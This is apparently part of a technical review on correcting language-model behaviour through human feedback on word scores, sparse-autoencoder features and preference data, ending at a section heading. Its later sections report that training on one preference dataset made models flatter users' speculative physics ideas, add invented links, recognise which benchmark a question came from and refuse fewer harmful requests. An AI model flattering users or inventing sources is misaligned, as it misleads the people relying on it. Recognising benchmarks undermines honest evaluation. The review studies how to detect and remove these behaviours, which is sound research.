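Lee and colleagues tested XMD's effect on accuracy with simulated feedback instead of users' clicks on words. For feedback on single sentences, they used existing annotations that mark the important words in SST, a collection of short film reviews. They trained BigBird, a language model similar to BERT that can read longer texts, to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then tested it on SST and on reviews from three other sources. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

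| Explanation loss | SST (training source) | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Squared | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| Absolute | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

The squared loss raised accuracy on long film reviews from 82.0% to 94.5% but slightly lowered it on Amazon reviews. The absolute loss improved all four results. In the abstract, Lee and colleagues claim gains of up to 18%, but the largest gain in their tables is the 12.5 points on long film reviews, a 15% increase relative to the starting accuracy.

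The gain also depends on an unusually low starting point. Lee and colleagues don't report how many times they trained each model or how much the results varied. Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird on SST three times without a penalty, and its average accuracy on long film reviews was 89.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz repeated the experiment with 15 training runs in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024). The table compares the results on long film reviews when gradient-based scores guided the training. Ferreira and colleagues report F1 instead of accuracy.

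| Study | Training runs | No penalty | Squared loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Not reported | 82.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 3 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 95.5 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 15 | 91.0 | Not tested | 91.1 |

With the absolute loss, the gain shrinks from 12 points to about 6 and then to almost nothing. The experiments differ in some details, but much of XMD's main result probably comes from comparing a good run with a bad one.

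For hate speech, Lee and colleagues trained BigBird on posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. They simulated the whole-task view by removing every word on a list of group names. They applied the penalty to sentences the classifier had got right, those it had got wrong, or both. Besides Stormfront, they tested on HatEval (tweets), GHC (posts from Gab) and Latent Hatred, a collection of implicit hate speech.

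| Sentences corrected | Explanation loss | Stormfront (training source) | HatEval | GHC | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.5 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| Correctly predicted | Squared | 89.2 | 90.1 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| Correctly predicted | Absolute | 89.1 | 90.1 | 59.3 | 64.9 |
| Wrongly predicted | Squared | 88.9 | 86.3 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Wrongly predicted | Absolute | 89.3 | 88.8 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
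| All | Squared | 90.0 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| All | Absolute | 89.7 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 70.2 |

Lee and colleagues report an improvement on both the training source and the new ones, but no version of the correction helped on all three new sources. Of the 18 results on those sources, ten are better than without a penalty and eight are worse. Correcting wrong predictions with the squared loss gave the largest gains, 3.4 points on GHC and 3.1 on Latent Hatred, but lowered the HatEval score by 1.9 points. The HatEval and GHC column headings are probably swapped in one of the papers, because Joshi and colleagues report starting accuracies of 63.7% on HatEval and 89.4% on GHC, almost exactly the reverse of XMD's.

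These results don't show whether the correction worked in any of the cases. The fault was that the classifier flagged harmless posts when they named a group, and overall accuracy can rise or fall for many other reasons.

### The timing test

Only the timing test involved people. Two graduate students annotated 50 sentences, some by correcting the model's word scores in XMD and others by marking the important words from scratch. Each method used different sentences so that the students wouldn't already know the text. Annotating a sentence took about 60 seconds with XMD and 110 seconds from scratch.

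Lee and colleagues then used these times to simulate two annotators working within a fixed time limit. XMD's advantage was clearest when the annotators had less than an hour, especially on reviews from new sources. But two people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the test measured only their speed. Someone who starts from the model's highlights may work faster partly by accepting highlights they would not have chosen.

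Joshi and colleagues timed a larger group of 178 crowd workers on 200 film-review sentences. Marking the important words took 110 seconds per sentence when the worker already knew the label, and choosing a label took 141 seconds. They estimate that 30 minutes of marking improved the classifier about as much as 24 hours of labelling. This is hard to believe, because 30 minutes is enough to mark only 16 sentences, while 24 hours is enough to label 615. They trained each model only three times, and they suspect that labels from new workers initially made the training data less consistent.

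### Other experiments with the same penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a version of the penalty that uses plain gradients. A person marks the inputs that shouldn't matter, and training penalises the squared gradient of the model's log probabilities with respect to those inputs. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because a relevant input can have a small gradient when the model is sure of its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

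They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, while in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, a small network got 99.6% of the training images right but 55% of the test images. Penalising reliance on the squares raised test accuracy to 96%, the same as the network reached on ordinary digits.

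Based on their experiments, Ross and colleagues also recommend strengthening the penalty until it is about as large as the task loss. Developers normally choose such settings by testing on data held back from training, but here that data contains the same false pattern, so a model that still relies on it may score better. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far stronger penalty reduced the network to guessing. XMD simply adds the two losses. In the worked example, a classifier that gave "hate" a 95% probability would have a task loss of 0.051, so the squared explanation loss of 0.047 would be about the right size.

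A correction may not need many marked examples. Ross and colleagues trained a network on simple coloured images that it could classify by either of two rules. Marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, made the network switch rules, and 50 were enough if every small training batch included some of them. A developer who has collected only a few clicks could also put some of the marked examples in every batch.

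Ross and colleagues also tried the penalty without anyone marking inputs. They trained a network, then trained another with a penalty on the inputs the first had relied on most, so that an expert could choose between models that used different evidence. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already reached normal accuracy. This could help when someone suspects a flaw but hasn't identified it, although a person still has to recognise which model uses better evidence.

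Kennedy and colleagues later applied a squared penalty to group names in BERT and reduced false alarms on New York Times articles. They repeated the experiment with Stormfront posts, training ten models for each method. Accuracy on the news articles rose from 92.3% to 95.4% with the stronger penalty, but only to 92.5% when they deleted the names instead. F1 on Stormfront posts hardly changed.

The word scores of their Gab classifier also show which words replaced the group names. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words that counted towards hate, while "poisoned" rose 357 and "punished" rose 491, which looks like progress. But "stayed", which has no obvious connection to hate, rose 5,606 places. A penalty can stop a model from using one word without ensuring that it uses a better one instead.

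Joshi and colleagues compared six forms of the explanation loss and three ways of scoring words. Adding the loss made little difference on film reviews from the training source but often helped elsewhere. The best evidence outside film reviews comes from a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With gradient-based scores and the squared loss, F1 on sentence pairs from a new source rose from 46 to 54. But the results depended heavily on the method. With scores from a separately trained scoring model, one form of the loss reduced accuracy on long film reviews from 90% to 75%.

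A general list of positive and negative words worked about as well as annotations on individual sentences. With gradient-based scores and the absolute loss, the list gave 95.8% accuracy on long film reviews, compared with 95.5% for the annotations. The list did worse on artificial tests of specific skills, such as handling negation, but it makes sense to try it first because it needs no new annotation.

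Joshi and colleagues' hate-speech experiment is the most worrying for users of XMD because it measured the fault directly. For each group name, they compared the false-alarm rate on posts containing that name with the rate on all posts, then added up the differences. A lower total means the classifier treats posts about different groups more evenly.

| Explanation loss | Stormfront (training source) | HatEval | GHC |
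|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Squared | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| Absolute | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Ranking | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Both losses in XMD made the gaps larger. The ranking loss, which XMD doesn't offer, cut them by almost half. It adds no penalty once the other words score higher than the group name.

The two penalties had different targets, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Kennedy and colleagues'. Kennedy and colleagues pushed the scores of group names towards zero and left other words alone. Joshi and colleagues also gave every other word a target of 1, so the squared and absolute losses pushed the model to treat even "the" and "of" as important. Their scaling may have added to the problem by turning group names into evidence against the predicted label. XMD shouldn't have the first problem, since words nobody clicks keep their old scores,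 but it could have the second.

### Better scores, same reliance?

Explanation regularisation is meant to change which words a model relies on, but it could change only the word scores, because training reduces the explanation loss in whatever way is easiest. For example, a penalty on a word's gradient could make the model's output level off, like the insult score in the last section. The gradient would then be zero, but the model would rely on the word as much as before.

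Ferreira and colleagues tested for this by guiding training with one scoring method and checking the result with others. They trained BigBird on film reviews annotated to mark the important words. One guiding method used attention weights from the model's top layer, which control how much information each word passes to the others in that layer. Another used gradients, and a third, attention rollout, combined attention weights from all layers.

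They measured how well each method's scores separated the marked words from the rest, where 50 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect separation. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole model, served as an independent check. They chose settings that favoured accurate classification in the ordinary version, and required the explanation loss to be close to its lowest possible value in the forced version. The last column gives F1 on long film reviews.

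| Guidance during training | Guiding method's own score, before → after | DecompX score | F1, long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.5 | 91.0 |
| Attention, ordinary | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 |
| Gradients, ordinary | 50.7 → 53.8 | 58.0 | 91.1 |
| Attention, forced | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 | 90.6 |
| Gradients, forced | 50.7 → 81.5 | 61.3 | 75.8 |
| Attention rollout, forced | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 | 89.6 |

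When attention guided the training, the model's attention scores became much more like human ones, but its DecompX scores did not change. A layer-by-layer check showed that this was because training had changed only the top layer, where the attention scores were taken. Gradient guidance, the kind XMD uses, barely changed even the gradient scores. Only forced guidance with gradients or rollout made the DecompX scores match the marked words better, but it also made the model less accurate on reviews from new sources.

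Ordinary attention guidance still raised average F1 on long film reviews by about two points, even though the model didn't appear to rely more on the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues found that guidance mainly reduced the number of bad training runs. Better performance on new data is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the reasons people gave it.

These results are a serious problem for "add" clicks but are less relevant to "remove" clicks. Ferreira and colleagues trained a model to rely on words that people had marked as important, and never tried to stop it from using a known false cue. Redirecting a model to a whole set of words is a bigger change than making it ignore one. The study also used only one model and one task. The annotations may partly explain the drop in accuracy under forced guidance, because a review's verdict can depend on words that nobody marked.

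Experiments that did strike out a cue suggest that a network can learn to stop relying on it. Ross and colleagues mixed measurements of flowers into a medical dataset so that a network could use either to predict the label. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so it had relied on them. When they trained with a penalty on those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with or without them. The digit experiment also supports this, since a network that still relied on the grey squares would have continued to fail when their shades became random.

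Kennedy and colleagues likewise counted false alarms on news articles, a check that doesn't depend on word scores. Their penalty may also be harder to reduce without really changing the classifier. It uses scores calculated by blanking words out, so a name with a score close to zero has little influence, at least in the contexts the software tried.

Striking out a word may therefore still be useful, but the objection does apply to XMD's own evidence. Ross and colleagues used very small networks, and Kennedy and colleagues scored words differently. Lee and colleagues never tested whether the corrected classifier still relied on group names. Someone could test XMD by planting a false cue in the training texts, removing it with XMD and checking whether predictions still follow it. In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggested planting cues in text for this kind of research. Until someone runs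 that test on a similar classifier, a developer using XMD should at least swap the group names in some new sentences and see whether the predictions change.

### Telling a text-writing model what to ignore

XMD's penalty doesn't transfer easily to models that write text. In a classifier, each input word has one score per label, but in a written answer, each input word has a separate score for every token the model writes. A user would have to decide which of those scores to correct.

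The idea of telling a model what should and shouldn't count does carry over. In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) use focus instruction tuning to train a language model to follow instructions to focus on one feature of the input, ignore another, or do both. A feature can be a broad property, such as a text's genre or a person's gender, whereas XMD deals with single words.

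The training examples show the model how its answer should depend on the request. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the researchers have linked travel writing with the answer "contradiction". If the instruction is to ignore genre, the target is the correct answer. If the instruction is to focus on genre, the target for a travel text is "contradiction", even when that is wrong. Training then minimises the usual loss on these targets:

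loss = −log(probability of the target answer, given the task, the focus instruction and the text)

Because the same text appears with different targets, the model has to use the instruction to answer correctly. Lamb and colleagues also balanced the training data so that genre didn't predict the correct answer. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and tested them on data where genre agreed with the correct answer 90% or 10% of the time. When instructed to ignore genre, the models stayed above 80% accuracy even on genres absent from training.

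Lamb and colleagues also used BBQ, a set of questions that test for social stereotypes. In one example, a man and a woman are at an engineering interview, and the model has to work out from the text who asked a technical question. A biased model might choose the man even when the text points to the woman. They trained the models on six kinds of bias and tested them on three more. The models followed the instructions about as well on the new kinds as on the original six, and paraphrasing the instructions made little difference on the genre task.

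This evidence avoids the main weakness of word scores because it measures whether the answers change. Most of the tests had a fixed set of answers, but Lamb and colleagues also ran a version of BBQ in which the models wrote out their answers and another language model graded them. The instructions still worked, but each question had one correct answer, so the test doesn't show that a model could ignore a stereotype throughout a long essay.

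The training caused little measurable damage to other abilities. Ratings of how well the models followed ordinary instructions changed by at most 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence. The models started at about 30%, and guessing gives 25%, so they had little accuracy to lose.

Focus instructions give users more control than an XMD click, which changes the classifier for everyone until someone retrains it. A user can tell the model to ignore gender in one question and ask about it in the next. But users can also get stereotyped answers, because training rewards the model for giving them when told to focus on the stereotype. Preparing the data also takes more work than in XMD. Developers need examples in which they know both the feature and the answer it wrongly suggests, and Lamb and colleagues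 took these from existing datasets rather than from people inspecting the model. Larger models may already follow such instructions without special training, but either way the user has to know which feature to name.

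## Correcting the features a model uses internally

XMD lets people correct word scores, but these scores cover only the words in the input. A classifier may also rely on a more diffuse concept, such as whether a biography is about a woman. Sparse autoencoders make some of these internal concepts visible, so people can decide which ones the model should use.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one number often rises for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mix of many numbers.

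A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation down into such directions, or features. Its encoder gives every feature a strength, which is zero for most features on any one token. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, give the standard loss for training one:

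loss = squared reconstruction error + c × (sum of the feature strengths)

The error term keeps the rebuilt activation close to the original, while the penalty on the sum of the feature strengths favours using few features. Suppose an activation has two numbers, 3 and 4. One feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 rebuilds it exactly. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and strengths 3 and 4 also rebuild it exactly, but their strengths add up to 7, so the loss is lower with the single feature. Many newer autoencoders drop this penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

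An autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to find, so it can find ones the developer hadn't thought of, but it can also miss some. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as there were numbers in each activation. The reconstructions still left out between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and people can't inspect the remainder.

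### How a feature gets its name

A new feature is identified only by a number. To name it, a developer runs a large collection of text through the model and picks out the passages where the feature is strongest. They can also switch the feature off and see which next tokens become more or less likely. A person or another language model then looks for what the passages have in common and writes a short description.

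Descriptions of a model's features can be misleading. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to describe features from the passages that activated them. One feature is labeled "Derogatory and offensive", but its examples include a tame joke about a bartender and some advice on living under an alias. Another is labeled "Ethical considerations", but one of its examples is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Someone who strengthened that feature to make a model more ethical might also get more of these closing lines.

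### SHIFT: judging the features behind a classifier

Marks and colleagues used a method they call SHIFT to correct a classifier through its internal features. The classifier used Pythia-70M's activations to decide whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly in the training data.

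The researchers first estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's probability for the right label. They approximated this effect with integrated gradients because switching features off one at a time would have taken too long. This left 67 features that mattered. They read the passages that activated each one most, along with the tokens it made more likely, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They then set all 55 to zero whenever the classifier ran. In a further version, they also retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with the 55 features still off.

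The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched each person's profession and the percentage that matched their gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The researchers trained the ideal classifier on balanced data.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
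|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ideal | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Before the correction, the classifier's predictions matched gender more often than profession. Afterwards, they matched gender only slightly more often than the 50% expected from a classifier that ignores it. A classifier that still relied on gender would have kept misclassifying male nurses and female professors.

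Human judgement also worked well for choosing features. When the researchers instead used gender labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%. They tried the same procedure with neurons, the individual values in the activations, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

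Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows in advance what the unwanted signal is. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because the people judging the features had built the gender signal into the data themselves. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people who weren't warned of a flaw mostly failed to reject the model. Gender may be easier to spot because anyone reading the features would recognise it, but a less familiar flaw could easily go unnoticed.

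### SHIFT on larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which finds the important features with less computation. CircuitLasso records the feature strengths once, then fits a weighted sum of them to predict the label, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A person still has to pick out the gender-related features. The table shows profession accuracy on balanced data, in per cent.

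| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| CircuitLasso, then retrained | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Ideal | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

On the larger models, switching features off did much less by itself. SHIFT reduced how often the 2-billion-parameter model's predictions matched gender from 79.5% to 51.6%, but profession accuracy rose by only three points. The classifier had stopped using gender but had not learned to use much else. Retraining fixed this even though the data was still biased, presumably because the classifier then had to rely on the remaining features. Retraining is therefore essential on these models, although Marks and colleagues treat it as optional.

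CircuitLasso selected 59 features on the largest model, compared with 71 for SHIFT, and cut the computing time from about 15 minutes to under two. These times exclude the manual inspection of the features, which probably takes longer than either calculation, so selecting fewer features may be more useful than reducing the computing time.

A simpler method, concept bottleneck probing, did nearly as well on the larger models. Its classifier uses only how closely a text matches each of a set of concepts, so nobody has to interpret features. It reached 90.1% on the 2-billion-parameter model and 94.7% on the larger one. If a developer can list the relevant concepts in advance, this method is probably worth trying before asking people to judge features.

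### Replacing the human judge

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the person in SHIFT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude scored how closely each feature related to gender and to profession, based on the five passages that activated the feature most and the five tokens it promoted most.

Karvonen and colleagues compared the model's scores with human labels using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers had adjusted the instructions after seeing cases where the model and the human labels differed. The model also tended to call features unrelated to a concept when they were related. In SHIFT, that mistake could lead to switching off a feature the classifier needs.

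The researchers' aim was to compare autoencoders, so they scored each one by how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (ideal accuracy − accuracy before)

By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before retraining. Across autoencoders, scores with and without the language model's judgement correlated at 0.81, so the judge makes little difference to which autoencoder looks best. A developer correcting a classifier may still need a judge, because a feature that strongly affects the prediction may be the one the classifier should use.

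An autoencoder trained on general text may have no feature for a rare concept, and people can't remove a feature that doesn't exist. To address this, Muhamed and colleagues used five example biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text, then trained the autoencoders further on it. Using these specialised autoencoders in SHIFT raised accuracy in the worst group by 12.5%. The researchers used balanced labels to help choose which features to switch off, so the result shows that better features were available, but not that people would have picked them.

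### Features inside preference training

People can ask whether a classifier's feature is relevant to the label, but for a model that writes text, they first need to know which features training rewards. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) left a Gemma-2 model unchanged and trained a small added network on preference pairs to turn the model's features up or down. The network's adjustments showed which features helped it favour the preferred responses.

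The preference loss depended more on the network's adjustments to style features than on its adjustments to features for ethics, safety and honesty. When the researchers cancelled the adjustments to ethics, safety and honesty features in the 2-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 2.63. Cancelling the adjustments to formatting and punctuation features raised it to 5.12. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the first change raised the loss from 2.46 to 2.67, and the second raised it to 3.21. A language model had sorted the features into these categories, and its agreement with manual labels ranged from moderate to good.

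They then trained new networks that couldn't change the style features. Scores on a truthfulness test rose by four points for the smaller model and by less than one for the larger. But the writing stayed poor. Before this training, the larger model won 34.7% of comparisons on a standard test of written answers. It won 0.2% with the added network, and 5.6% when the style features were blocked. Because the added network damaged the model so badly, the network may not use features the way ordinary preference training does. The result is still a good reason to check whether preference data mainly rewards style.

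A developer can also build the features into the reward model. Zhang and colleagues replaced its usual final layers with a sparse autoencoder and a single weight for each feature:

reward = sum of (feature strength × feature weight)

Suppose a response activates a politeness feature with strength 4 and a harmful-advice feature with strength 3, and their weights are 0.5 and −1. The reward is 2 − 3 = −1. If a developer changes the harmful-advice weight to −2, the reward falls to −4, while responses without harmful advice keep the same reward.

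Zhang and colleagues tried such an edit by multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety-related prompts and hardly changed for other responses. The readable design didn't make the reward model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, and the next best model in the comparison scored 72.5. However, an automatic measure chose the feature to edit. The researchers also didn't train a language model with the edited reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edit would make a model write safer answers.

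### Seeing what preference data will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire (2026) look for unwanted lessons in the preference data before training starts. Their method compares preferred and rejected responses feature by feature, shows the user the main differences, and lets the user remove or strengthen a concept during training.

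The researchers applied the method to 259,842 pairs of responses from Dolci, an openly available preference dataset. Single features were often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers combined features that tended to be active together into 814 groups. In each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is noticeably active only in the preferred response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. A group's score is the average of its features' values. For example, a group of ten refusal features scores (1 − 4) / 10 = −0.3 if one is active only in the preferred response, four only in the rejected one, and the rest count as 0.

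The researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 topics, based on what the two responses were about and regardless of which one was preferred. They compared each group's average score within a topic with its average elsewhere. Suppose the refusal group averages −0.2 on dangerous requests and +0.05 on everything else. The difference is −0.25, so training on the data teaches the model to refuse less often when a request is dangerous. This comparison is necessary because preferred responses may simply be longer, which makes almost any feature more likely to appear in them. To exclude chance results, the researchers kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

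A separate analysis groups the prompts by topic. This helps distinguish a welcome increase in refusals of dangerous requests from an annoying increase in refusals to give harmless advice. An interactive viewer ranks the results from both analyses and shows a description and examples for each. The 512 topics and 814 feature groups give over 400,000 possible combinations, so what a person notices will depend heavily on the ranking.

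### How well the predictions held up

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. They measured how much each feature group changed between the model's responses before and after training. The topic-based predictions had an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes. The prompt-based predictions had an R² of 0.58. A weaker result is expected for these because they often concern behaviours that appear in only about 0.1% of the data.

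An R² of 0.9 is impressive but limited in scope. The predictions and the outcome measurements used the same kind of features, and the test prompts came from Dolci itself. A group with a misleading name could still change exactly as predicted.

The predictions about safety therefore needed a separate check. The viewer had shown many pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. On standard safety tests, the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after training. This finding about a widely used dataset didn't depend on the feature names being right.

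### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Once a user has found an unwanted concept, the most direct correction is to change the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly the response expresses the concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose response A has a reward of 5 and uses a lot of bold text, so its concept score is 3. Response B has a reward of 4 and no bold text. With λ = 0.5, the corrected rewards are:

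A: 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5

B: 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 4

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's chance of being preferred falls from 73% to 38%. A smaller correction of λ = 0.2 would leave A slightly ahead, at 4.4 to 4. A negative λ rewards the concept, so λ = −0.5 would raise A's reward to 6.5. With DPO, the developer can apply the same correction to the score computed from the language model's own probabilities.

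Subtracting s is safe only if the concept is independent of the qualities the developer wants to keep. If the best answers in the data also use more bold text, the correction can penalise part of what made them good.

Bhalla and colleagues compared this with other ways to stop a model from learning a concept. Developers can filter out the examples or tokens that express it. They can instruct the model to express the concept during training, so that it learns to do so on request instead of by default. They can also push the model's activations towards the concept during training, which leaves less for the training to add.

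The researchers first tested these methods on faults they had planted by rewriting the training responses for 5% of the prompts. The planted traits included overconfidence, excessive cheerfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins. All the methods reduced the traits, but filtering out tokens worked less well for broad traits like cheerfulness, which no particular word expresses. The researchers measured the traits with directions computed from example responses, not with autoencoder features. An autoencoder can still help a user find a concept, even if another detector is better for correcting it.

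### Side effects on formatting

DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. These are easy to count with a text search, so this experiment didn't need a language model as judge. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time and checked what happened to the other four.

Filtering tokens and correcting the reward worked best overall. Both often returned formatting to about its level before DPO, with little loss of accuracy on general tests. But every method strongly affected kinds of formatting it didn't target. A detector trained to recognise bold text, for instance, seems to have learned to detect elaborate formatting in general. A user who wanted fewer emojis could also lose useful tables.

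Autoencoder features caused fewer of these side effects but also reduced the targeted formatting less. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder may split bold text into several features, such as one for web-style markup and another for LaTeX, a typesetting language. Removing only some of these features leaves part of the behaviour in place. People therefore need to see the related features together before deciding what to remove.

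### Restoring refusals

Bhalla and colleagues ran the safety experiment on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After ordinary DPO on Dolci, the models refused fewer requests than before, both harmful and harmless. The data had apparently made them more compliant in general. A good correction would restore the refusals of harmful requests without restoring the refusals of harmless ones.

Correcting the reward was the only method that did this fairly consistently across the models, and it kept much of DPO's gain in general accuracy. The researchers could also adjust the strength of the correction, since a larger λ produced more refusals of harmful requests. Unlike filtering, which can only remove a bad lesson from the data, changing the reward can teach the opposite lesson.

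Pushing the activations towards refusal while training on the preferred responses worked poorly and even weakened the model's internal direction for refusal, as if training had counteracted the push. Applying the push to the rejected responses worked better. Many of these were refusals that the model was being trained to avoid. Adding instructions during training gave no consistent benefit, so the researchers dropped it from the safety results.

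### Narrow behaviours are harder to remove

The prompt-based analysis had found four more specific problems. The data taught the model to flatter users about their speculative physics ideas, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and add links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive subjects. DPO increased all four behaviours.

The researchers report the correction that worked best for each behaviour. All four behaviours became less frequent on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Picking the best of several methods tends to make results look better than they are, so the results for the other three behaviours are weak.

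In the physics problem, the model already flattered users a lot before DPO, and Dolci contained few other clear examples of flattery. Increasing λ returned flattery roughly to its earlier level, but increasing it further reduced accuracy on general tests without reducing flattery. For the fan fiction, the behaviour still increased after the researchers removed the matching examples from the preference data. They then found many more such examples in data from the earlier stage of fine-tuning. When an unwanted behaviour appears in preference data, it is therefore worth checking the earlier training data too.

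Broad traits were easier to strengthen. Increasing the reward for playfulness made the model steadily more playful, but its accuracy on general tests fell. A developer would have to choose how much accuracy to give up for the change in tone.

Bhalla and colleagues present their viewer as a way for users to give detailed feedback, but in the main text they report no test with outside users and no measurement of how long an inspection takes. They chose the concepts themselves. It is unknown whether other people would find the same problems, agree on what to remove, or notice when a description was wrong.

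### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

A person's verdict on a feature is more useful if the feature is a stable part of the language model and not an accident of how the autoencoder was trained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this stability in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by training autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and comparing each with a version trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as a strict match only if the two features agreed closely in both the encoder, which detects the feature, and the decoder, which adds it back. The table shows the percentage of strict matches for two types of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B.

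| Training tokens | Standard autoencoder | Autoencoder that keeps only the strongest features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 41.1 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 47.3 | 28.9 |

Even with 50 million tokens, more than half of the features had no strict match. The threshold for a match is somewhat arbitrary, and most features had a recognisable counterpart under a looser test. But people may interpret two loosely matched features differently. In one pair, the feature from the smaller training set was described as being about cancer and other medical topics, while its counterpart was described as being about mathematical expressions and code. In a closely matched pair, both descriptions were about comparative words such as those followed by "than".

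These autoencoders were trained on different amounts of data, so some of the disagreement may come from the smaller ones being undertrained. But Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that even autoencoders trained on the same data learned substantially different features when they started from different random points. They also cite a more encouraging 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which the unstable features carried little information and fell into groups that did reappear. This is a reason to ask people about groups of related features, as in Bhalla and colleagues' viewer.

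A correction can work even if another autoencoder would have produced different features. If switching off a set of features stops a classifier from relying on gender, it doesn't much matter whether those features are the only way to divide up the model's activations. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data made features more reproducible but didn't consistently improve results on an automated test based on SHIFT.

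Reproducibility matters more when people treat a feature's name as a fact about the model or want to reuse their verdicts. A list of 55 irrelevant features applies only to the autoencoders that produced it, so if the developer replaces the autoencoder, people will have to judge many features again. Before asking people to judge many features, a developer could train a second autoencoder from a different starting point and prioritize the features that appear in both.

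## Training on passages that people mark as good or bad

People can read an answer and mark the passage where it went wrong without seeing the model's internal features. Developers have used such marks mainly to train reward models to score passages and to have the language model rewrite the marked passages.

### One reward model for each kind of error

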